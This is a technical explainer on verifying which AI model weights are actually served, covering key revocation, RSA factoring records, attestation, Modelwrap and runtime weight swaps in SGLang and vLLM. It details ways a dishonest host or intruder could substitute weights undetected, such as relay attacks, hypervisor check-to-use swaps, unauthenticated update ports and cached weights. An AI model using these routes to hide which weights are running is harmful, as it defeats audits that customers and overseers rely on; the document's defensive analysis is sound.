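Suppose a thief copies Heron's signing key on 10 August and the publisher finds out in October. Rejecting every signature by that key would invalidate versions 1 and 2, which the publisher signed before the theft. Accepting signatures dated before 10 August would also fail, because the thief can backdate a forged statement. A trusted timestamp solves this because an independent service signs the hash of the signature together with the current time, so the thief cannot obtain a timestamp for a past date.

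Bachmeyer (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post to a security mailing list, proposes on this basis that the revocation notice state the time of the last signature known to precede the theft.

- The signature on version 2 has a timestamp from June, so it remains valid. The customer should still see a warning that the publisher later revoked the key.
- The signature on version 3 is genuine but dates from September. It becomes invalid, and the publisher has to sign version 3 again with a new key.
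- A forgery made in September becomes invalid as well, whatever date the thief wrote in it.

The rule is only as reliable as the publisher's estimate of when the key was stolen. If the key had leaked in May, a forgery with a July timestamp would pass. An earlier cut-off is safer but means the publisher must re-sign more genuine releases. A timestamp also doesn't indicate quality, so the faulty version 2 still has a valid signature after this procedure.

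Sigstore's ten-minute certificates avoid most of the problem, since a thief who finds the key the next day can't use it. But a customer who checks the model a year later needs evidence that it was signed within those ten minutes, so short-lived certificates depend on the time recorded in the log entry. These certificates also move the risk to the login account behind them. Someone who takes over that account can obtain a fresh certificate and put a valid signature on a malicious model, and the publisher will notice only if it watches the log. Because there is no long-lived key to revoke, customers then have to reject the particular log entries, or everything the account signed during the break-in.

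### How slowly revocation works

The BlackLotus malware showed how long an old, genuine signature can remain useful to attackers. Microsoft fixed a flaw in a Windows start-up component in January 2022, but PCs continued to accept older versions because their Microsoft signatures were still valid. BlackLotus, which security researchers described in March 2023, installed its own copy of an old version on fully updated machines and used the flaw to take control before Windows loaded.

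Every signature involved was authentic, and Microsoft had not lost a key. The remedy was to add the old components to a list of forbidden software in each PC's firmware. Microsoft released such an update in May 2023 but left the new blocks switched off, because they would have stopped recovery discs and backups containing the old components from starting. In mid-2024, about two and a half years after the original fix, administrators still had to switch the blocks on manually.

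A publisher that withdraws a model would face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Some customers will have tested their products with Heron 2 and will not want it to stop loading overnight. But blocking a model is technically easier than changing a PC's firmware, and a hospital can usually put the previous version back within hours. BlackLotus is therefore better evidence of publishers' hesitation to revoke than of how long revocation has to take.

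### When the algorithm ages

A key can also become insecure without being stolen, because attacks on its signature algorithm get easier. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key and sign anything with it.

Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. The previous record, an 862-bit number, had fallen on 3 September. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost of that earlier calculation at about 4,900 GPU-days, or $414,000. AI coding agents helped to adapt the software to graphics processors, but the algorithm was an established one, the general number field sieve. For a number N, its running time grows roughly as

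- exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 80 times as much work as factoring the 862-bit number, and would cost about $30 million at the same prices. A 2048-bit key takes about 90 billion times as much work as the 862-bit number. These estimates are only good to an order of magnitude because the formula leaves out practical limits such as memory, but they explain why Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers 2048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

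Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and another to forge signatures with them. RSA keys of 2048 bits or more, which TUF's specification already requires, remained secure.

Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack on RSA without padding, the formatting normally added to a message before the key is applied. For a 2048-bit key, the attack cuts the number of operations from 2^112 to 2^90, but the attacker must first send billions of queries to a device that holds the key. Some code-signing systems use hardware that accepts such queries, so publishers that use these systems should limit and monitor the requests the hardware answers.

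In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms they did not name. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so if a signature scheme is affected, its older signatures are as exposed as its new ones. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers as well.

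Researchers are also attacking the newer algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a method that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses. Another Anthropic paper, from 30 November, concerns the mathematics behind two US post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, its attack is theoretical and has no practical impact. Publishers have good reason to change algorithms soon and to choose software that lets them change again.

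### Signing an archive again

For bare keys and conventional certificates, the 2025 releases of the OMS library supported elliptic-curve keys on the standard curves P-256, P-384 and P-521. They did not support RSA or any post-quantum signature. The factoring records do not apply to these signatures because elliptic-curve keys depend on a different mathematical problem.

A publisher that changes signing algorithms has to decide what to do about the models it has already signed. Once others can forge signatures under the old algorithm, an old signature alone no longer shows that a model is genuine, so the publisher should deal with those models before then.

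1. List every signature on every model, with its algorithm, key and date. The US National Security Agency gave operators of national security systems similar advice on 2 December, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It also told them to give priority to signatures on firmware and to keys built into hardware, which may be impossible to update later.
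2. Verify each old signature and hash the files again, to avoid putting a new signature on weights that someone has altered in storage.
3. Sign the manifest with the new algorithm and obtain a new trusted timestamp. Keep the old signature and its timestamp as evidence of the original date.
4. Ask the authors of other statements, such as test results, to sign those again.
5. Distribute the new public keys and tell customers when to stop accepting the old ones.

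Hashing takes most of the computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 2.3 TB in 32 minutes, and at that speed an archive of 1,000 TB would take one machine about ten days, which is manageable for most publishers. Finding the original signers may be harder, since a testing company may have closed or an engineer may have left. If they can't be found, the publisher can sign only a weaker statement, that it verified the original signature on a certain day while the algorithm was still sound.

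All this assumes that the hash function remains secure. If only the signature algorithm is broken, the hashes in the manifest still identify the same bytes, and every cross-reference between records still works. If SHA-256 were broken, the publisher would have to rehash every file, and every provenance record that identifies a model by its old root hash would need to be replaced.

Signing everything again would also give Heron 2, the withdrawn model, a new signature. If that signature is dated later than version 3's, a customer who judges versions by the time in the log would take Heron 2 for the newest. The publisher can prevent this by marking the new signature as archival and stating the original release date and the withdrawal in the signed text, or by keeping a TUF targets file that leaves out version 2.

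## Verified boot and hardware attestation: tying the record to the weights that are loaded

Manifests and update protocols deal with files that the customer can hash, but many customers never have the files. Suppose a hospital uses a hosting company that runs Heron, the imaginary medical model. The hospital may have the publisher's signed manifest and know that version 3 is current, but it can't hash the files on the company's disks or see which weights are in the memory of the company's graphics processors (GPUs). It needs evidence of which weights the company has loaded, and that evidence must be reliable even if the company is dishonest.

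### Verified boot and measured boot

Verified boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the next and runs it only if the check passes. The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a phone's chain of checks, which starts in hardware and ends at the file system.

1. The hardware protects a root of trust, on which every later check depends. The first check covers the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system.
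2. The bootloader checks a signed block of metadata. On boards from the manufacturer Digi, the bootloader contains the public key for this signature, and the metadata holds the expected hashes for the next stages.
3. The bootloader hashes each small partition whole, such as the one with the kernel (the core of the operating system). If a result differs from the expected hash, Android doesn't load.
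4. The kernel checks the larger partitions, which don't fit into memory, block by block as programs read them. A component of the Linux kernel called dm-verity does this with a Merkle tree.

Each check relies on the one before it. An attacker who could change the expected Merkle root could also change the data to match, so the Linux kernel documentation describes dm-verity as one part of a verified boot path.

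In measured boot, each stage records the hash of the next stage and then runs it, whatever the hash is. The hashes go into special registers that software can't set to a chosen value. It can only extend them:

- new value = H(old value || H(next component))

A malicious component can't remove its own trace, because the previous stage recorded its hash before it ran. The final register value also depends on the order in which the components were recorded. The hardware signs the register values on request, and a remote party uses them to decide whether to trust the machine.

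A phone's manufacturer chooses the keys for verified boot, but on a rented server the operator might choose them. The hospital can therefore learn little about the hosting company's machine from verified boot alone, and also needs the signed measurements. Many systems use both. According to the Android Open Source Project, a phone can include a digest of its verified-boot metadata in a hardware attestation, so that a remote party can compare the digest with a list of known good systems.

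### What a hardware attestation contains

Hosted models often run in a confidential virtual machine, a kind of enclave whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. Cohere, an AI company, sells hosted models in such enclaves under the name Model Vault Encrypted. The fields listed in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* are typical of what a customer receives.

| Part | What it tells the customer |
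|---|---|
| Launch measurements | Hashes of the firmware, kernel, start-up settings and operating system |
| Security settings | For example, whether the host can debug the virtual machine |
| Version numbers | How recent the processor's security patches are |
| Report data | A value that the enclave supplies, such as a public key |
| GPU evidence | The GPU's model, its firmware measurements and whether debugging is off |
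| Signatures | That the evidence comes from genuine hardware, by way of the manufacturers' certificates |

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic form of an attestation as

- attestation = Sign(processor's key; H(code), nonce)

The nonce is a random number that the customer chooses for each request, so an operator can't replay an old report. The customer checks the signature, the nonce and the hash of the code.

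The hash is useful only to someone who knows its expected value. Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* adds that the company's software is open source and anyone can rebuild it to the same bytes, so an outsider can confirm that the measurements match code they can read.

A model needs a GPU as well as a processor, so the protection has to cover both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The GPU produces its own attestation and releases the keys for an encrypted connection only after the chain of evidence is verified. The weights then travel to the GPU over this connection, so the host can't alter them on the way.

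Even a genuine, fresh report may come from the wrong machine. Suppose the hosting company runs an enclave with the expected weights and an ordinary server with a cheaper model. When the hospital sends a nonce to the ordinary server, the server forwards it to the enclave and passes back the enclave's correct report. The hospital verifies the report and then sends its questions to the ordinary server. A nonce doesn't prevent this relay, because the enclave did answer the hospital's challenge.

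The remedy is to bind the report to the connection. Cohere's enclave generates a key pair at start-up, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts the public key in the report data. The customer's software encrypts each request to that key, so the ordinary server can still forward the report but can't decrypt the requests. A customer who verifies a report on a web page and then connects in the usual way doesn't have this assurance, so Cohere describes the attestation display in its own app as informational.

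Hardware attestation depends on the processor's signing key staying secret. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. An operator with an extracted key could sign a report containing any measurements it chose, even for a machine with no enclave. This matters because the party with physical access is often the one the customer wants to check. Cohere's *Security Model* lists deep physical access as a remaining risk, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

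### Why launch measurements miss the weights

Measured boot usually ends before the server reads the model. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) describe attestation of confidential virtual machines in general as limited to static boot-time measurements. Asking for a new report every few minutes doesn't remove this limit, because a fresh report shows that a machine with those launch measurements is running now, but not what it has read since launch.

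Some designs deliberately make the enclave independent of the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes an enclave containing a generic program that receives weights and runs them. The same program can serve many models and seldom needs changing. If the hosting company ran Heron this way, the hospital would see the same measurements for version 2, version 3 and a quantized copy of either.

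One remedy is to put the weights in the virtual machine's disk image, so that the measurements cover them too. But the operator then needs a separate image for every model, even though most of each image would be the same system software.

Another option is to have the enclave check the publisher's signature at start-up. The measurements would cover the checking program, so the hospital would know that the check had run. The weak point is the disk, because it belongs to the host, and the host's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) answers every read request. A malicious hypervisor could exploit the check-to-use gap by supplying version 3 when the enclave hashes the files and version 2 when the server loads them a minute later.

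### Modelwrap, step by step

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, built a tool called Modelwrap to solve this problem and published its design in February. The enclave's measurements cover the Merkle root of the weights and the kernel code that checks every block against that root. Both are in place before the enclave reads any weights.

1. The operator names a Hugging Face repository and an exact commit. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory structure.
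2. Modelwrap packs the files into an image in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. The layout follows a numbered specification, and the packing software runs at fixed versions, so the same commit always produces the same bytes.
3. A standard utility divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hashes each block, builds a Merkle tree and outputs the Merkle root.
4. The operator writes the Merkle root into a configuration file, which also identifies the server software, and publishes the file. An automated job calculates the measurements that an enclave with this configuration should have. It signs them and records them in Sigstore's public log.
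5. The enclave starts. The kernel command line, a line of settings that the kernel receives at start-up, contains the hash of the configuration file. The processor measures this line, so a different Merkle root would lead to a different measurement. The boot software then checks that the configuration file on disk matches the hash.
6. The kernel makes the image available as a read-only disk. Whenever the server reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and checks it against the Merkle root. If the check fails, the server gets a read error instead of the data.

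Tinfoil's February post describes step 5 more simply, with the Merkle root itself on the command line. The indirect version above comes from Tinfoil's technical documentation. The result is the same because the measurement depends on the Merkle root in both versions.

If the hypervisor swaps in version 2's shards after launch, the first block that differs from version 3 causes a read error, and the server can't finish loading. The timing of the swap doesn't matter, because dm-verity checks the data as it enters the enclave. The server needs no modification, since the kernel does all the checking.

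A dm-verity disk normally has a header that gives the size and position of the hash tree, and a malicious host could edit that header to weaken the check. The public code for Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) has ignored the header since version 0.2.1 and instead calculates these values from data that the attestation covers.

Linux also has an option to check each block only on its first read, which saves processing time. According to a copy of the kernel's documentation hosted by OpenBMC, this option detects tampering that occurs while the machine is off, but not while it is running. Modelwrap is meant to stop a host that changes the disk between two reads, so an auditor should confirm that this option is off.

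dm-verity stops protecting the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, because the server no longer reads them from disk. The host still can't write to the protected memory, but software inside the enclave can change the weights there, and some serving software does so as a normal feature.

The Merkle root also covers only one disk. If the server can fetch an adapter over the network, it can apply the adapter on top of weights that pass every check. The measurements identify the server software, so a customer could find out whether it can load adapters this way, but somebody has to read the code and the configuration. Tinfoil also offers writable encrypted volumes for customers' data, which the attestation does not cover. The host can restore an older copy of a volume, including any adapter stored on it, without detection.

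### The arithmetic for a 140 GB model

Tinfoil uses 140 GB of weights as its example. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes and can cover 128 blocks in the level below.

| Level | Blocks | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140 × 10⁹ / 4,096 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 34,179,688 / 128 |
| Second level | 2,087 | 267,029 / 128 |
| Third level | 17 | 2,087 / 128 |
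| Fourth level | 1 | 17 / 128 |

Each result rounds up to a whole block. The Merkle root is the 32-byte hash of the single block at the top, and it commits to all 140 GB.

To check one block of weights with no hashes in memory, the kernel hashes that block and one block from each of the hash tree's four levels. A tree that joined hashes in pairs, like the one in a transparency log, would need 26 levels for the same data. When the server reads the weights in order, the kernel can reuse hash blocks already in memory for neighbouring data, so most reads require much less work than the first.

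The four levels contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.10 GB, which is 0.79% of the weights. The percentage hardly depends on the size of the model because each level is 128 times smaller than the one below:

- 1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

Linux has a similar feature for single files. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, the feature builds a Merkle tree for a file, makes the file read-only and checks every later read. It protects files one by one, just as a manifest lists them, so something else has to ensure that the file at each path is the expected one. With dm-verity, the tree covers the whole image, including file names and directories.

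### What the checking costs

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models between 549 MB and 554 GB in size. The company was testing its own product, so the timings are best treated as indicative.

- The Merkle tree added about 0.8% to the storage, as the arithmetic predicts.
- Building the image took 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB one. The operator does this once per version.
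- Loading took about 80% longer on a fast solid-state disk with none of the data already in memory. At that rate, a load that normally takes one minute would take 1 minute 48 seconds.

The slower loading affects only start-up, and it avoids the need for a separate pass over the files. The penalty would probably be smaller on a slower disk, since the processor could hash some blocks while waiting for others. Tinfoil reports that Linux 6.19 makes such reads about 35% faster. If 35% is the increase in reading speed, the penalty would fall from 80% to about 33%.

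The enclave also reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without the protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput when serving models, while standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30–40%. Encrypted transfers to a GPU ran at about 10 GB per second, so sending 140 GB of weights to a single GPU would take about 14 seconds. They did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the virtual machine.

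These overheads seem low enough that they need not determine the choice for a service that loads a model once and runs it for days. They matter more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

### From the Merkle root back to the signed record

The hospital now has an attestation that leads to a Merkle root, and a manifest from Heron's publisher that lists a SHA-256 hash for each file. Both may describe the same weights, but nobody can calculate one from the other without the files. Someone has to make the connection:

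1. Download the commit that the hosting company's configuration file names.
2. Verify the files against the publisher's manifest and signature.
3. Run Modelwrap on the same commit, with the same layout specification.
4. Compare the resulting Merkle root with the one in the configuration file.
5. Check that the enclave's measurements match the signed release for that configuration.

Anyone can do this for a public model. The first four steps only need to be done once per version, so the hospital could rely on an auditor who signs the result. The publisher could make this even easier by signing a statement that lists both the manifest's root hash and the Merkle root.

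Modelwrap compares the download with Hugging Face's own checksums but does not perform step 2. If an intruder uploaded altered weights to the repository, the tool would package them unchanged, and the enclave would prove that it was running those weights. The publisher's signature is needed to show that the weights are the publisher's, because attestation shows only which weights a server loaded.

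A new Merkle root also doesn't always mean new weights. Modelwrap's code mixes the repository's name and commit into every hash, so a commit that only fixes a typo in README.md changes the model's Merkle root. An OMS signature can leave that file out. A customer who sees a new Merkle root therefore needs the manifest to tell whether the weights changed.

For a private model, outsiders can't carry out the first three steps. They can still check whether the Merkle root changes, which would expose a silent replacement. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a further use, in which an auditor tests a model inside an enclave while the developer keeps the weights secret. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this arrangement with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters.

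Strictly, the auditors then know only which Merkle root they tested, although McCann-Sayles and Verma write that they know they are testing the correct weights. If the developer's public service attested to the same Merkle root, customers would have good evidence that the audit applied to the model they were using. Without that second attestation, the developer could submit one version for testing and serve another.

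An operator can also replace the weights openly. According to Tinfoil's instructions, the operator prepares the new commit, puts the new Merkle root in the configuration file and publishes a new release. The enclave's measurements then change, and the signed release contains the new expected values.

Tinfoil sends requests through a router, a program in its own enclave with a fixed list linking each model's name to a repository. Changing the list would change the router's measurements, but publishing new weights in a listed repository does not, because the router looks up the latest release. The same model name can therefore refer to different weights over time. The customer's software accepts the new weights without a warning, since it checks whether the measurements match a properly signed release.

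The replacement does leave a public trace, because the release is in Sigstore's log and the router publishes the release and expected measurements for every model it serves. A hospital that has approved one version of Heron should store that version's measurements and compare them itself. The hospital also needs a way to learn when that version is out of date.

### Hashing once and signing every answer

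Modelwrap prevents the server from loading the wrong weights. The enclave in Duddu and He's prototype, the Trusted Model Environment, instead hashes whatever weights it has loaded and includes the hash in a signed record of each answer. They published the design in September 2026.

1. At start-up, the enclave computes one SHA-256 hash over the base model and its adapter.
2. It creates a signing key in protected memory, and a hardware attestation vouches for that key. Later signatures then need no new report from the processor.
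3. For each answer, it signs a hash that covers the instructions to the model, the input, the record of the weights, and the output.

The customer can compare the weight hash with an expected value and keep the record as evidence of which model gave the answer. Under Sharif's draft standard, a dishonest provider could write a false hash into such a record. In Duddu and He's system, the software that writes the hash runs inside the enclave, so the customer can check its measurements.

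Including the adapter is an advantage over a Merkle root for the base model's disk, but the enclave never recomputes the hash. If the server replaced its weights an hour after start-up, every later answer would carry a valid signature over the old hash. The record would be out of date even though nobody had attacked the cryptography.

Duddu and He say they hash the copy of each input that is already in protected memory, so the host cannot change the data between hashing and use. Weights need the same care, because if an implementation hashed the file on disk and then read it again to load the model, the hypervisor could supply different data the second time.

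Hashing took 58–65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a machine with 32 virtual processors and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight is 16 GB, so a 140 GB model would take eight to nine minutes at the same speed. The prototype computes a single hash over all the weights in Python. A better implementation could probably be much faster, since Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed an 8-billion-parameter model in about a second, though on a larger machine.

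Signing each answer added little to the running time. In one of the three applications that Duddu and He tested, measuring and signing added 0.07–0.13% with a full hardware attestation for each record, and 0.003–0.005% with the key inside the enclave. That application's running time included extra models that screen the answers for leaks, so the percentages would be higher for a plain chat service.

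*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) goes further and records everything that enters the enclave after launch. A protected component extends a running hash with each input before the application receives it, much as measured boot does with software. The user calculates the expected hash and compares it with the recorded one. Weights that the host supplies after launch would count as an input, so replacing them would change the hash.

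The method added 0.5–18% to the running time of two small image-recognition networks, depending on the network and how many images it processed at once. The larger obstacle is that the user has to know every input. A hospital with its own private enclave could do this, but a customer of a public service could not, because other people's inputs enter the same enclave.

The table below compares three designs for the hosted version of Heron. The first results column is for a generic loader whose attestation covers only the launch.

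| Change | Generic loader | Modelwrap | Weights hashed at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host substitutes version 2's shards before loading | No sign of the change | Loading fails | Signed answers carry version 2's hash |
| The operator officially releases version 2 | No sign of the change | The enclave's measurements change | Signed answers carry version 2's hash |
| The server downloads an adapter while starting | No sign of the change | No sign of the change | The hash changes, if it covers the adapter |
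| Software in the enclave rewrites weights in memory later | No sign of the change | No sign of the change | No sign of the change |

An operator could combine the last two designs, using dm-verity for the base model and a signed hash of what the server has in memory after loading. This would cover the first three changes but still not the fourth.

### Protecting weights without identifying them

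Many enclave systems are instead meant to keep the weights secret from the company that hosts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the model's owner can do this.

1. The owner stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a key management system.
2. The enclave starts and sends this system a hardware attestation containing a temporary public key.
3. The key management system checks the attestation and encrypts the decryption key to the temporary public key.
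4. The enclave recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and loads them.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows the same pattern and releases the key only if the software, hardware and policy settings are all on the approved list. This assures the owner that only approved software can read the weights. The customer can tell which software is running but not which model.

Encryption offers some protection against replacement. Methods such as AES-GCM detect any change to the encrypted data, so a host without the key can't alter the weights undetected. But if the owner had encrypted versions 2 and 3 of Heron with the same key, the host could supply the older file, and the enclave would decrypt it without an error.

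A separate key for each version would prevent this. It would also let the owner withdraw a model from servers that already have it on disk, which an update protocol can't do. If the owner refused to release version 2's key, no enclave could load that version again after a restart. Enclaves already running it would continue until someone stopped them.

The owner has to withdraw old enclaves as well as old models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired enclave with a known flaw, present its genuine attestation, and obtain the key if the enclave is still on the approved list. Like a rollback, this attack doesn't require a forged signature.

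Cohere's documentation is unclear about whether its service's measurements cover the model weights. The measurements it lists cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference software, the rules for which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware. A Merkle root on the kernel command line protects the system's main disk. The list does not include the weights, yet Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the system image, the model or the configuration changes the measurements.

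Both can be true if the weights are part of an image that the measurements cover. Cohere may well have built the service that way, but a customer can't tell from the list of fields which value would change if only the weights changed. A customer who relies on the statement should ask for that value and ideally compare it before and after a model update. The service was still in beta when Cohere published the answer.

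As with Tinfoil, an approved replacement passes the check. On AMD hardware, the customer's software downloads new lists of approved measurements and installs any that carry the right signature, so the hospital's connection would keep working after Cohere changed the model. Every response comes with an attestation certificate, which the hospital can store. If the measurements cover the weights, comparing these certificates would show when the approved system changed, but not whether the model or the software around it had changed.

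## Serving software: weights replaced while the server runs

None of the enclave designs compared above would reveal that software inside the enclave had changed the weights after loading them. SGLang and vLLM, two common open-source programs that run language models on GPUs and answer requests over a network, can by design replace a model's weights in memory without restarting.

### Why servers accept new weights

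Developers added hot swaps mainly for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the serving software uses one copy of the model to write answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights of its own copy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The two copies differ after a single training step. Hao, Hegde and colleagues explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM* that the server needs the latest or fairly recent weights for its answers to be useful to the trainer. The trainer therefore sends new weights after each step or every few steps.

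Sending new weights through files is slow. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, timed updates of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*. An update took several minutes through the disk, 53 seconds by network broadcast, and 7.2 seconds by copying directly from the trainer's memory to the server's. Training stops during an update, so over 1,000 updates the direct method saves nearly 13 hours compared with the broadcast.

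### SGLang's update commands

SGLang has three documented ways to deliver new weights to a running server.

- **From disk.** The caller sends a path, and the server loads the checkpoint it finds there.
- **From tensors.** A trainer that shares the server's GPUs hands over the tensors in memory.
- **Over a network group.** The trainer and the servers join a communication group. The trainer broadcasts the weights, and each server process keeps the part it needs.

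With the second and third methods, the trainer opens an update session, sends the weights in one or more batches, and closes the session. The server then converts the weights into the layout its GPU routines require.

Only the first method involves a file that could be compared with a signed manifest, and SGLang doesn't make the comparison. The request has fields for the path, the file format and several options, but none for an expected hash. SGLang's `--model-checksum` launch setting compares the model's files with a list of checksums, but it is off by default and may not cover updates made after launch.

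The three methods work only if the operator started the server with an administrator key and the caller presents that key. An ordinary API key isn't enough. On a related server, SGLang-Omni, anyone who can reach the server can use its administrative commands unless the operator sets a key, according to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*.

In the direct method that LMSYS timed, the trainer writes the weights into the server's GPU memory through the network hardware, without involving the server's processor. The server therefore can't hash the weights as they arrive and would have to hash them in GPU memory afterwards.

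SGLang's version for image-generating models can also undo a failed update. If one component fails to load, the server restores the others by reloading them from the original path. But if someone has overwritten the files at that path since the server started, the rollback loads weights that the server has never run.

### vLLM's four phases

Until recently, each training framework had its own code for sending weights to vLLM. In May 2026, Hao and colleagues announced a standard procedure with four phases.

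1. **Initialization** opens a channel between the trainer and the server, once per training run.
2. **Start** prepares the server to receive weights.
3. **Update** transfers all or some of the weights. The trainer can repeat it for a large model.
4. **Finish** runs any remaining processing, such as quantization.

At first, the weights could travel by broadcast between GPUs or through shared memory on one GPU. vLLM's current documentation, *Weight Transfer*, lists several more transports. One sends only the weights that changed, so the complete new model may never exist as a file on the server. Another installs published versions that nobody can alter afterwards, which would make it easier to tie a swap to a signed record. The documentation doesn't describe checking the weights against a manifest or an expected hash for any transport.

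The commands work over HTTP only if the operator starts vLLM in developer mode. vLLM's *Security* tells operators never to use that mode in production. The server's API key doesn't protect the update command, so anyone who can reach the port could replace the weights. An optional gRPC interface offers the same operations without authentication.

| Method | Do the weights pass through a disk? | Documented check against a manifest or hash | Who may call it | Who supplies the version label |
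|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, from disk | Yes | None during the update | Holders of the administrator key | The caller |
| SGLang, from tensors | No | None | Holders of the administrator key | The caller |
| SGLang, network group | No | None | Holders of the administrator key | The caller |
| vLLM, weight transfer | Not with broadcast or shared memory | None | Anyone who can reach the port, in developer mode | The caller |

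A failed update can leave a server with weights that match no version. If vLLM's update command fails, the model stays partly reloaded, yet the server still passes its health check. The trainer has to repeat the whole procedure before anyone uses the model again. SGLang-Omni handles this more safely by keeping the server paused after a failed network update.

### What the version label is worth

Both programs report a `weight_version`, but neither computes it from the weights. A customer might easily mistake this label for evidence of which weights are running. In SGLang, the label is `default` unless someone sets another one. Both programs also have a command that changes the label without changing the weights.

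A server can have the wrong label even when its operator is honest. In LMSYS's direct method, the trainer transfers the weights first and sets the label with a separate command. If the trainer crashed between the two steps, the server would hold the new weights under the old label.

The label is still useful inside a training run, where the same team controls the trainer and the server. SGLang attaches it to every answer, so the trainer can match each answer to the weights that generated it. A single answer may come from two versions, because both programs can pause a half-finished answer, swap the weights and continue. For a 200-token answer interrupted after 120 tokens, SGLang can report that one version generated tokens 0 to 119 and another generated the rest.

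SGLang can also report which version of the weights processed each part of the prompt. This matters because servers cache intermediate results for text they have already processed. If the operator doesn't clear the cache during a swap, the new weights continue from results the old weights produced. A signed answer with a single weight hash, as in Sharif's draft, could not describe either case correctly.

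### Starting a server without reading the disk

Operators who only serve models and never train them also have a reason to avoid the disk. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (August 2026) reports that Ling-2.6-1T, another trillion-parameter model, took 527 seconds to start on a machine with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, and that loading the weights took about 495 of them. (Another table in the same post puts the loading time at 405–411 seconds.) A service that restarts after a crash is therefore down for almost nine minutes, most of which it spends rereading the same files.

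LMSYS's solution is to keep the weights in GPU memory while the server restarts.

1. A separate program on each GPU, the cache daemon, loads that GPU's share of the weights from disk and converts them to their final layout.
2. When the server starts, it sends the daemon its settings.
3. If the settings match the daemon's, the server uses the weights where they are, without copying them. If they don't match, the server normally loads the model from disk.

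Loading then took 0.63 seconds, and the whole start-up took about 32 seconds. Hashing the files first would cancel the time saved, since hashing a terabyte takes about 14 minutes at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured.

The server and the daemon compare settings that include the model's path and revision, how the model is divided among GPUs, the quantization method, and the GPU and software versions, but not a hash of the weights. Suppose a company started the daemon in June with version 2 of Heron, the imaginary medical model. In September, it overwrites the files with version 3 under the same path, verifies them against the new manifest and restarts the server. If nobody has restarted the daemon or changed the revision setting, all the settings match, and the server resumes with the faulty version 2 even though the new files passed the check.

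An older technique copies the weights from another server. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly*, from December 2025, describes how a new server requests the addresses of a running server's weights, then reads the weights directly from that server's GPUs. For DeepSeek-R1, this cut loading time from several minutes to seconds. It also saved about 600 GB of local storage, because the new server doesn't need its own copy of the files.

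A new server that copies its weights from a running server receives whatever that server currently holds. If someone has hot-swapped the running server's weights, every server that later copies from it gets the swapped weights too. LMSYS proposes a scheduler that chooses the source server by its model, how the model is split across GPUs, and the server's health, but none of these criteria would reveal the swap.

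Both techniques skip every check that depends on reading files at start-up.

- A signature check just before loading covers files that the server then doesn't load.
- SGLang's checksum setting has the same limitation, since it verifies files.
- dm-verity, which checks disk blocks as programs read them, has nothing to check.

The checks still have some value if they ran when the daemon or the first server originally loaded the model. But the check-to-use gap then lasts as long as that program keeps running, which could be weeks instead of minutes. An operator could limit the gap by restarting the daemon from verified files on a schedule and after every new release.

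### Adapters loaded at run time

vLLM can also add adapters to an unchanged base model while it runs, if the operator turns on two settings. The caller sends a name and a path, and customers then select the adapter by giving its name as the model. There is no field for a hash. With another option, the caller can replace an adapter and keep its name, so the name works like an alias.

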